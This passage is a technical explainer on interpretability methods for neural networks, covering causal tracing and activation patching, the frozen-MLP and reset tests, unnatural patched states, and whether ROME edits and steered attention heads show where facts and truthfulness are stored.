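As a result, a researcher can miss a component that the model uses. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, an attention head supplies "Nobel" to a neuron that predicts "Prize" when it receives "Nobel" and "Peace" together. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone has no effect because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace".

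Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back completely, even though the head still copies a wrong word and the embedding at the position of "Peace" is still wrong. Neither error affects the output, because the software inserts the value the neuron had on the clean prompt, when both were right. A trace that restores one component at a time would show that only the neuron brings "Prize" back, although on the clean prompt the neuron could not have responded without the head.

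Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in general, the restored output of a component in layer N was computed from clean versions of everything in layers 0 to N−1. They say that a successful restoration identifies a "cross-section" of the circuit. The restored components are enough to recover the answer from that point on, but they may not include earlier parts of the circuit.

Noising detects the missing head, because corrupting it in the clean run makes the model lose the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest replacing one word at a time. If only "Nobel" changes, "Peace" is still correct, so restoring the head alone brings "Prize" back. Restoring it does nothing if only "Peace" changes, because the head already copies the right word. Together, the two experiments show that the head supplies "Nobel". In a real model, though, the researcher doesn't know the circuit in advance and has to guess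 which corruption would expose a hidden component.

### Subtracting one layer's score from the next

Comparing neighboring layers might seem to isolate one layer's contribution. If restoring the state after layer 14 recovers 30% of the total effect and restoring it after layer 15 recovers 45%, we might credit layer 15 with the extra 15 percentage points.

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this idea to networks that compress data into a short code and then reconstruct the data from it. They measure the effect of each layer in the compressing half by replacing all of its activations with those from another input and recording how far the code moves. A layer's "direct" contribution is its effect minus the next layer's effect. They prove that these contributions add up to the total effect, because each subtracted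 term cancels against the following one.

The proof is correct, but the cancellation works for any list of numbers, so it can't show that the individual differences measure contributions. In the networks that Roy and colleagues describe, each layer receives input only from the one before it, so every whole layer is a complete cut. By the argument above, replacing any of them has the same effect. All the differences should then be zero except the last one, where the next effect is zero by definition, so the formula attributes the whole effect to that layer.

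Causal tracing usually restores one position, which is not a complete cut, so its scores can vary from layer to layer. To see what the difference then measures, compare restoring h(i, l−1) with restoring h(i, l). The two restored runs can differ in two ways:

- At position i, the run restored at l−1 lets layer l's attention collect material from other positions, some of them corrupted. The run restored at l has the material that attention collected in the clean run. This can make the score rise.
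- At later positions, the run restored at l−1 gives layer l's attention a clean state to read at position i. In the run restored at l, those positions have already read the corrupted state. This can make the score fall.

The MLP in layer l is not in this list because it works on each position separately. Given clean input at position i, it recomputes its clean output. If attention brings nothing corrupted to position i at layer l, and no later position attends to i at that layer, the two runs are identical from then on. The difference between their scores is then exactly zero, even if this layer's MLP recalls the fact.

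Networks A and B show this if we give each of them three layers and two tokens, a subject and a last token. In A, layer 1 looks up the answer at the subject, layer 2 copies it to the last token, and layer 3 does nothing. In B, layer 1 does nothing, layer 2 copies the code, and layer 3 looks it up at the last token. A full trace gives these scores for both networks:

| Restored state | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
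|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Subtraction shows the copying in layer 2 as a loss of 7 at the subject and a gain of 7 at the last token. It gives zero for the lookup in both networks, so even the complete heatmap doesn't distinguish the two networks.

The same interpretation applies to the average trace of GPT-2 XL, where the effect at the last subject token peaks at layer 15. The effect could rise because attention collects information about the rest of the name, and fall because attention has already copied the result to later tokens. Other explanations are possible because some heads make the right answer less likely, so restoring their clean output lowers the score. Increases and decreases within the same layer can also cancel out.

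At the last token, the effect of restoring a state must increase between the embedding and the final layer. If the corruption is elsewhere in the prompt, restoring that token's embedding has no effect, while restoring its final state fully recovers the uncorrupted prediction. The trace can only show at which layers the increase happens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a particular word, and patches in states from a run without the instruction. At a single position, patching layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. When the model had obeyed the instruction, patching later layers raised the probability, by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

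### When one group of tokens reads another

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives a detailed example of such a handover in Laya, a 28-layer encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a marker token followed by a name and a description, and the model scores the option at the marker. Because tokens in an encoder can attend in both directions, the marker's hidden state can include information from the words that follow it.

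In the clean run, every name is next to its own description. For the corrupted run, Khan and colleagues moved each name to the next option and left the descriptions where they were. The option with the right description still counts as correct, but the model often follows the misplaced name instead. In their fine-tuned version of Laya, accuracy on 320 questions fell from 90.3% to 26.6%. They then restored all states of one kind at one layer, such as every marker after layer 16. The score is the recovered share of the correct option's lead over its strongest competitor, so 1 means full recovery. These are the results for half of the questions, with layers numbered from 0:

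| Restored states | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers, names and descriptions together | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The markers' score rises as the names' score falls. Restoring the markers does little up to layer 12, because they still take in information from the misplaced names in later layers. By layer 20, the markers already contain that wrong information, so restoring the names does little. In between, both can help. At layer 16 the two scores are 0.90 and 0.56, which add up to 1.46. Restoring markers, names and descriptions together gives a fairly flat line, since it covers the information both before and after it moves from the names to the markers. The line stays a little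 below 1 in the early layers, probably because only 86% of the names could be restored, those where the old and new name had the same number of tokens.

A separate experiment supports this interpretation. When Khan and colleagues prevented the markers from attending to their own option's name in layers 14 to 17, the share of questions on which the model followed the misplaced name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names hardly changed. When they blocked one layer at a time, the effect was by far the largest at layer 16 (41.2 percentage points), where the markers' score also jumps from 0.41 to 0.90.

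Other layers also mattered but left no such trace. When Khan and colleagues replaced the output of all attention heads in a layer with its average, the effect was largest at layer 12, where the share of questions on which the model followed the name fell to 54.7%. Yet the scores for markers and names were almost the same at layer 12 as at layer 8. The replacement is a crude test, and it also lowered accuracy on the original questions to 85.0%. Still, we would expect this result if layer 12 performed a computation that the model can repeat once its input is clean.

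The markers also carried information in the early layers, despite their low scores there. A simple classifier could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy as early as layer 0, where restoring the markers recovered almost nothing. The classifier and the trace can disagree because a restoration score depends on whether later layers use the information in the restored state.

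On the other half of the questions, which used different sets of options, the handover was in the same place but less abrupt: the markers' score rose from 0.14 at layer 15 to 0.70 at layer 16 and 0.88 at layer 17. All the questions were synthetic, and Khan and colleagues tested only one architecture. They also caution that their interventions create activations that never occurred in training, and that another method might shift the boundaries by a layer or two.

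*Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar exchange in a different kind of model. The experiment hid one visible token, the source, and measured how much worse the model predicted another token, the target. Early in the layers studied, restoring the source reversed 96.2% of the damage, and restoring the part of the target's state that accumulates new information reversed 5.9%. By the last of these layers, the figures were 51.6% and 88.9%. Restoring the source still helped when the target's state already held most of the needed information, so the two scores again add up to more than 100%.

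Differences between layers are therefore a reasonable guide to where tokens exchange information, provided that other experiments follow. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model compares numbers, used them to choose which attention heads to test. Recovery at the last token rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55, so the study then patched that layer's heads one by one. For heads in layer 14, it also had to restore the previous layer's state at the same position, because a single head's clean output had almost no effect in an otherwise corrupted residual stream.

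## The layers after the restored state, and how freezing or resetting tests them

In a restored run, the later layers use their usual weights on unusual input. If the researcher restores the state at "le" after layer 15, the next layer receives one clean vector and six corrupted ones. Its attention module adds information from the corrupted vectors at "The", "Space" and "Need" to the restored state, so the vector at "le" then also differs from its value in the clean run.

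The score therefore measures what all the later layers do with a particular mixture. Let F be everything the model computes from this point to the probability of "Seattle". Then

indirect effect = F(clean state, corrupted others) − F(corrupted state, corrupted others)

Although F appears in both terms, the subtraction removes only the output that the later layers would have produced without the restoration. Suppose that the state is a single number, that restoring it raises it by 4, and that the later layers multiply it by 2. The score is 8, and it would be 0 if either the rise or the multiplier were 0. The 8 points therefore can't be divided between the restored state and the later layers, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. In the two-network example, network B scores 7 out of 7 only because a later layer contains the lookup table.

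To find out what the later layers contribute, a researcher has to intervene on them as well.

### One restored state and a whole picture

Text-to-image models illustrate the problem because the layers before and after the restored state do very different work. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from captions. A text encoder with 12 attention modules and 12 MLPs turns the caption into a list of vectors. A second network, the 70-layer UNet, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, using the caption vectors at each step. A decoder then turns the result into a picture.

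For the corrupted run, Basu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the words for one attribute of the picture, such as "Van Gogh" in a caption asking for a dog in his style. The picture no longer followed the caption. They then restored one module output at a time and scored each new picture with CLIP-Score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. In the text encoder, only restoring the output of the first attention module at the last token of the subject succeeded. This brought back objects, styles, colors and actions.

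These scores rank the modules but do not measure what share of the total effect each one recovers. Basu and colleagues used the CLIP-Score of the restored picture without subtracting that of the corrupted picture. They set a success threshold for each attribute after people had judged pictures for ten captions.

The trace shows where in the text encoder a single restored vector is enough to repair the caption, given a UNet that can already produce images in Van Gogh's style. The UNet still contributes to the result, because after the restoration it carried out every step with its own weights and turned a representation of "Van Gogh" into brushstrokes. If the UNet had random weights, the same restored vector would not have produced a painting.

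An editing experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Basu and colleagues changed the weights of the first attention module so that "Van Gogh" no longer produced his style. The edit worked for most paraphrases but failed for "Starry night painting", which shares no words with his name. When they used the same method to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, captions about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The edits stopped certain words from producing an image that the UNet could still generate.

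Basu and colleagues also traced the UNet itself. There, restoring a layer means copying its activations from the clean run at every denoising step, which is a much larger intervention than restoring one vector in the text encoder. Many layers could bring an attribute back, most of them in the last of the UNet's three parts. They differed by attribute: the first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colors or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. (Cross-attention layers are the ones that bring the caption vectors into the picture.)

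They also restored one UNet layer while replacing the entire caption with noise at every later cross-attention layer. When they restored one of the layers that had brought objects back before, the right object still appeared. The UNet's activations at that point evidently contained enough information about the object for the later layers to generate it without the caption. But those later layers still had to generate the object, and the evidence is example pictures rather than averages.

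The single decisive state in the text encoder is also specific to certain models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such state in two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They therefore used a different intervention on the UNet, giving most of its cross-attention layers the original caption, such as a request for a dog in the style of a certain artist, and a few neighboring layers a caption without the artist. If the style disappeared from the image, those few layers controlled it.

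In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two neighboring layers were enough to remove a style, and in SD-XL three of 70 were enough. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. The block of three neighboring layers that controlled who appeared as the British monarch started at layer 6, and the block that controlled who appeared as the US president started at layer 12.

So the picture can depend heavily on what a few image-generating layers receive. Yet in the 2023 traces, restoring a single cross-attention layer usually had little effect. This may be because the other cross-attention layers were still receiving the noisy caption, just as restoring one input of an AND gate doesn't restore its output while the other input is still corrupted. This explanation is a guess, since the two papers used different scores and somewhat different models.

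### Freezing the MLPs after the restored state

To test the role of the later layers in factual recall, Meng and colleagues modified their restored run. They first saved every MLP output at the subject token from the corrupted run. Then they restored the state at that token as before, but fixed the token's MLP outputs in all later layers to the saved values. The rest of the model, including the attention modules and the MLPs at other tokens, ran normally.

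The residual stream shows what changes. After the restoration at layer l, the state at a later layer k is

h(i, k) = clean h(i, l) + the sum of a(i, j) + m(i, j) over layers j from l+1 to k

In an ordinary restored run, each MLP computes m(i, j) from a stream that is now partly clean, so it can respond to the restored state. In the frozen run, m(i, j) is held at the value it had for the noisy subject. The restored state can then influence the answer only along paths that avoid the later MLPs at that token. Meng and colleagues describe the test as a way to probe such path-specific effects, which Pearl defined in 2001.

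Meng and colleagues compared the average indirect effect at each layer with and without freezing the later MLPs, using the same 1,000 facts. Freezing removed the effect of states in the lowest layers, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules in the same way produced no similar gap. Meng and colleagues conclude that MLP computation in the middle layers plays an essential role in recalling a fact.

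In an ordinary trace, the states just before and just after an MLP can have the same score even if the MLP recalls the fact. Freezing the MLP then lowers the earlier state's score, because the MLP can no longer respond to the restored state. In the two-network example, freezing the first layer at the subject would lower the embedding's score from 7 to 0 in network A, where that layer does the lookup, and leave it at 7 in network B.

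The comparison also indicates roughly where the necessary MLPs are. If a state in a higher layer keeps its effect while all the MLPs after it are frozen, the model can do without their response to it. If an early state loses its effect, at least some of the MLPs between the two states must matter. The test doesn't identify them individually, because each point on the curve comes from a run that freezes all the later MLPs at once. There are 42 MLPs after layer 5 but only 7 after layer 40, so some of the difference between early and late states may reflect how many modules are frozen. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because freezing the same numbers of attention modules produced no similar gap.

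The frozen MLPs keep their outputs from the corrupted run, which are responses to a noisy subject and may favor some other city. The effect is therefore lost both because the right MLP output is missing and because a wrong one is present. Freezing the MLPs at an average value instead could give a different curve.

Recall still needs attention, despite the attention result. The experiment froze the attention modules that write to the subject token, but not those at later tokens. Only attention can carry information from "le" to "downtown", so freezing the later modules would prevent any information about the subject from reaching the answer.

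The averages also hide cases that don't fit the pattern. Meng and colleagues show ten individual traces, five of which follow it. In a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric, restoring the state at the last subject token helped little, and the decisive states were at "Mitsubishi". In a prompt about Madame de Montesson, they were at "Madame". In another prompt, no subject token had a strong effect, so there was almost no effect for the test to measure.

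Even where the pattern holds, the frozen-MLP test shows that the MLPs' response matters in the corrupted run, but not what the MLPs do. They might retrieve "Seattle" from their weights, or they might rewrite information already in the state into a form that later attention heads can use. In both cases, restoring the early state would fail to recover the answer without them, so the curves could look the same.

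### Restoring one state and resetting another

Freezing holds one type of module at its corrupted value in all later layers. Another approach is to wait until the restored information may have reached another position, then erase it there once. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested this in two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B.

The models had to read a value from a bar chart. Each question named a category label on the horizontal axis and a series, which the chart's legend linked to a color. For the corrupted run, Niu and colleagues swapped two legend entries but kept the bars and the question the same, so the series name referred to a different bar with a different value. They used only questions that both models answered correctly for both versions of the chart.

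Their score compares the log probabilities of the two answers. Let M be the log probability of the original answer minus that of the answer for the swapped legend. Then

restoration = (M_restored − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

A score of 1 means the model again favors the original answer as strongly as in the clean run, and 0 means the restoration changed nothing.

First, they restored different positions one layer at a time. Restoring the legend entries had a strong effect in early layers and a weaker one later. As that effect declined, restoring the tokens that name the series in the question began to have an effect, and in later layers so did restoring the last token of the prompt. This sequence suggests that the information moves from the legend to the series name and then to the last token. But the restorations were separate experiments, and Niu and colleagues point out that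 such results don't establish a transfer between the positions.

In a single run, they therefore restored the legend entries at an early layer, let the model compute several more layers, and then reset the series name to its value from the corrupted run. They used 100 questions to choose the two layers for each model and measured the effect on 400 others, with no charts in common. Using the same questions for both steps would have exaggerated the result, because they chose the layer with the largest drop.

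| Position reset after restoring the legend | Restoration, Qwen2.5-VL | Restoration, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 0.910 |
| Series name in the question | 0.541 | 0.701 |
| Category label in the question | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| The two bars affected by the swap | 0.967 | 0.909 |
| Bars in another category | 0.967 | 0.910 |

Resetting the series name removed about 44% of the restoration in Qwen2.5-VL and 23% in InternVL3.5. The 95% confidence intervals for the reduced scores are 0.518 to 0.564 and 0.676 to 0.727, respectively, so the drops are far larger than the statistical uncertainty. Part of the benefit of restoring the legend therefore depends on what the later layers then compute at the series name. The first set of restorations could not show this because each changed only one position.

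The control resets test whether any interference at a later layer would have done similar damage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends such controls, which patch unrelated states. Resetting the bars is the weaker control here, because it may have replaced vectors with nearly identical ones, which would do no damage in any network. Exchanging legend entries doesn't alter the bars, and restoring the states at the affected bars had little effect by itself. The category label is a better comparison, because it comes after the series name in the question and can receive information from it. Resetting it caused a drop of 0.035 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.001 in InternVL3.5.

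More than half of the restoration survived the reset in both models, so several other routes remain possible. The last token may receive information directly from the legend. The series name may have passed the information on before the reset, or may receive it again afterwards, because the reset applies to only one layer and the legend entries are still available to later ones. A single reset cannot distinguish these possibilities. Path patching, which changes a state only for chosen later modules, is better suited to doing so.

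The surviving 0.541 also doesn't measure the share that travels by other routes. The reset inserts a vector from a run with the swapped legend, which may support the wrong answer as well as omit the right one. The drop would then overstate how much information normally passes through the series name. Redundancy would make the drop understate that amount. If the series name and a direct route could each restore the answer alone, resetting the series name would cause no drop, however much information it carried.

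Niu and colleagues tested only synthetic charts with fixed layouts, so these drops may differ in size on ordinary charts. Their experiment is still more informative about the later layers than a heatmap of separate restorations, because it disturbs one of the suspected steps while the earlier restoration is in place.

### States that the model never produces by itself

All of these experiments create combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. The later layers may respond to them with computations that play no part in the model's normal behavior, and a restoration could bring back the right answer through those computations.

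*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for patches that replace only part of an activation. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. The network has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit is disconnected from the output because its weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is dormant because its value is always 0.

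Suppose we patch from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1. Instead of replacing all three units, we can replace only the component along (1, 1, 0), the diagonal between the first two units.

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three units | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. But the second does so through unit 2, which no input ever activates, while the unit that normally carries the number still holds 1. Unit 1 differs between the inputs, and patching along the diagonal transfers that difference to unit 2, which can affect the output.

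Makelov and colleagues found similar behavior in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Their algorithm learns which direction in an activation to replace so that the model behaves as though "Mary" and "John" had swapped places in the opening of the sentence. They scored each patch by the percentage it removed of the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A score above 100% means that the wrong name now leads.

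| Location, at the last token | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the learned direction appears to encode the position of the names. Most of its effect disappears when the patch omits the component that the MLP's output weights map to zero, and replacing the whole activation slightly increases the model's preference for the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, although replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

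In the residual stream, by contrast, patching the learned direction, the direction without its disconnected part, or the whole vector has similar effects. No part of the stream is disconnected from every later module, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three name mover heads cannot use. They attribute the difference between the MLP and the residual stream to the transformer's structure. Information at the last token can bypass an MLP through the residual stream, so a patch inside the MLP can open a second path beside the normal one. Information can't bypass the residual stream at the same token position, because every update there is added to the stream.

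In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Part of this direction also has no effect through the output weights. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation too. They also note that the 46.7% in the MLP corresponds to a changed answer in only 4.2% of cases, and that a direction learned from a single pair of facts probably won't work for others.

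These objections weaken the test more than the warning. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that the roles of the three units in their small network depend on the choice of coordinates. They defend the 46.7% by arguing that three components with an effect of that size would change the answer. For the indirect object task, they also tested their directions on new names and sentences. The whole-MLP patch needs no such decomposition, and its failure remains the clearest sign that the learned direction misrepresents what this MLP normally does.

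*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem extends to several other kinds of patch. In three common methods, the patched states differed measurably from those the model produces on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues call such a difference harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes the model's behavior in a context the researcher hasn't tested.

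One of their examples is a network that chooses class A if the sum of three units is positive, and class B otherwise. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes to a B state, which gives

(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

The network now chooses A, as a researcher would hope, but only because the third unit has become active. In an extended version with a third class, C, the same patch switches the output from A to C when a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, whereas natural states would require a signal above 1. An experiment in a single context could miss this change.

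Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where an algorithm learns what to replace. They add a second training goal, which is to keep the patched state close to the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this goal a small weight brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. In a small artificial task, the distance between patched and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that smaller differences reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it. The goal also penalizes harmless differences, and they tested their refined version only in simple settings.

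A precaution that takes less computation is to check for unusual activations after patching. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, records the mean and covariance of each component's activations on ordinary inputs. It flags patched activations more than 2 standard units from the mean and calls them pernicious if they also have at least 10% of the original effect. This rule can only raise suspicion, since an unusual patch may still be correct. A suitable threshold also depends on the number of dimensions. GPT-2 XL's hidden states have 1,600, and in a normal distribution with that many dimensions, the typical distance from the mean is about 40. A limit of 2 would therefore flag almost every ordinary hidden state unless the software rescaled the distance.

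Restoring a whole clean hidden state avoids the most direct form of the problem, because the model itself produced that vector at the same position and layer on an ordinary prompt. The patch doesn't combine parts of two vectors, so it can't activate a dormant direction within the restored state the way the partial patch activates unit 2. There is also no learned direction for Grant and colleagues' remedy to improve.

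Restoring one hidden state mixes clean and corrupted states at different positions. If a layer's seven vectors are joined end to end, restoring "le" replaces one seventh of the result and leaves the rest corrupted. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging some coordinates between natural states can produce a state outside the set of natural states, for almost any shape of that set. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the unit circle, but the first coordinate of one and the second of the other give (1, 1), which lies outside it. Similarly, a clean "le" after a noisy "The Space Need" can be an abnormal input to the next layer, even though "le" itself is normal.

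What the researcher restores determines how soon abnormal vectors appear. Adding a clean MLP output to a corrupted residual stream immediately creates a vector that mixes clean and corrupted activations. A restored hidden state becomes mixed one layer later, when attention adds information from the corrupted positions. Restoring every position in a layer creates no mixture, but it always recovers the total effect.

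Freezing the MLPs is more likely than an ordinary restoration to produce unnatural states, because it adds MLP outputs computed for a noisy subject to a clean state at layer after layer. Some of the effect that early states lose may come from this mismatch rather than from the missing response of the MLPs. Freezing attention causes no similar loss, which is evidence against a general breakdown, but attention may write much less to the subject token, so freezing it may also disturb the state less. Measuring how far the states in each frozen run are from natural ones would help separate these explanations.

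## From a restored activation to knowledge stored in weights

The vectors in a causal trace exist only while the model processes a prompt. The model's weights, the fixed numbers in its matrices, hold what it learned in training. Because restoring the state at the last subject token brings "Seattle" back, and middle-layer MLPs contributed much of that state, researchers often conclude that the weights of those MLPs store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

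Meng and colleagues restored module outputs at the last subject token, ten layers at a time. Restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Based on this result and the frozen-MLP test, they proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs a vector that encodes memorized properties of it. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the total to the last token.

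The argument skips a step, because an MLP's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 responds to the Space Needle by adding 1 unit of a "Seattle" signal to the residual stream, and the MLP in layer 15 adds 3 more units for every unit it receives, whatever the subject. The clean run then ends with 4 units and the corrupted run with 0. Restoring only the layer 15 MLP's output brings back 3 of the 4 units, although its weights contain nothing about the Space Needle. A module's output can therefore score highly even when the fact is stored in an earlier layer.

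### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues recognized that tracing alone doesn't show how weights store facts, so they also intervened on the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one MLP so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris.

ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP, W, as a memory. The vector that enters W is a key, which identifies the subject, and the vector that leaves it is a value, which contains what the model recalls about that subject. The edit has three steps:

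1. Find the key. The software runs the model on the subject after 50 short random prefixes and averages the vectors that enter W at the last subject token.
2. Find a new value. An optimizer searches for an MLP output at that token that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing.
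3. Add a correction to W so that the old key now produces the new value.

The correction is a rank-one matrix, which means a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers:

edited W = W + u rᵀ

The row r measures how closely an incoming vector matches the key, and the matrix adds the column u to the output in proportion to the match. Meng and colleagues use statistics from Wikipedia text to choose r so that the correction disturbs other memories as little as possible.

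They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they wrote for this purpose. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the true one for essentially every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed the answer to every edited prompt, but it preserved the true answer for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

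Meng and colleagues then varied the token and layer they edited. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the average trace peaks. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

However, writing "Paris" into a matrix does not show that the matrix stored "Seattle" before. The optimizer in step 2 looks for any vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", and such a vector may work wherever the old answer came from. Makelov and colleagues show a formal connection between rank-one edits and the single-direction patches they studied. Like those patches, an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway through an MLP, whether or not that layer stores the fact.

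### Comparing traces with edits, fact by fact

If a trace locates the weights that store a fact, editing should work best in the layers where the trace for that fact is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completed correctly.

For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in groups of five neighboring layers. They took the highest score across all tokens as the tracing effect for a layer and divided it by the total effect. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, trying nine layers from 1 to 28, and scored each edit as

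rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

A score of 100% means the edited model is certain of the new answer. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. It worked at layer 6 even though the traces for many facts peaked far from that layer, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

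At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One weakness of this comparison is that nearly all the edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict within a layer. Paraphrases provide a better test, since the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in their scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing was still a poor predictor. It was no better for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, raising the explained variation in rewrite scores from 92.7% to 92.9%. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they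 located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

The mismatch might also arise because inserting a false fact differs from recovering a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some much closer to causal tracing. They made the edits with ROME, two forms of fine-tuning, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation in rewrite scores under any of these methods.

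| Editing task | Goal for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

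Tracing helped noticeably only with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy subject as causal tracing. Changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference, so Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise. This fits the view that a restoration score measures what a state can do in a corrupted context. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose a layer.

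Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the model carries information while it processes a prompt. They don't conclude that the traces are wrong, but they think an editor needs to know where changing the weights will have the desired effect. A transformer accumulates information over many layers, and they suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contributed. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

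### Edits to randomly chosen heads

ROME's success in many layers raises a more general doubt about using edits to confirm where something is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied this with truthfulness instead of individual facts. They repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and added a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs.

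Adding the direction at these 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure on randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect. At first, this looked like strong evidence, and a researcher who ran this control might reasonably have concluded that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

But the classifiers and the added directions came from the same activations. Where a classifier does poorly, the direction is also likely to be poor, so the control may have compared a good edit in one place with a bad edit in another. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit in each place by training the model to prefer true answers over false ones, while letting the training change only the outputs of the chosen heads. They judged the results by how truthful and informative the answers were.

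With these stronger edits, the 16 selected heads and many random sets of 16 all worked about as well as the same kind of training applied to the attention outputs in every layer. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 single heads chosen at random and found five that were each as effective alone, though none of the five had an accurate classifier. If each of several heads can control a behavior, success with one can't show that the behavior is located there.

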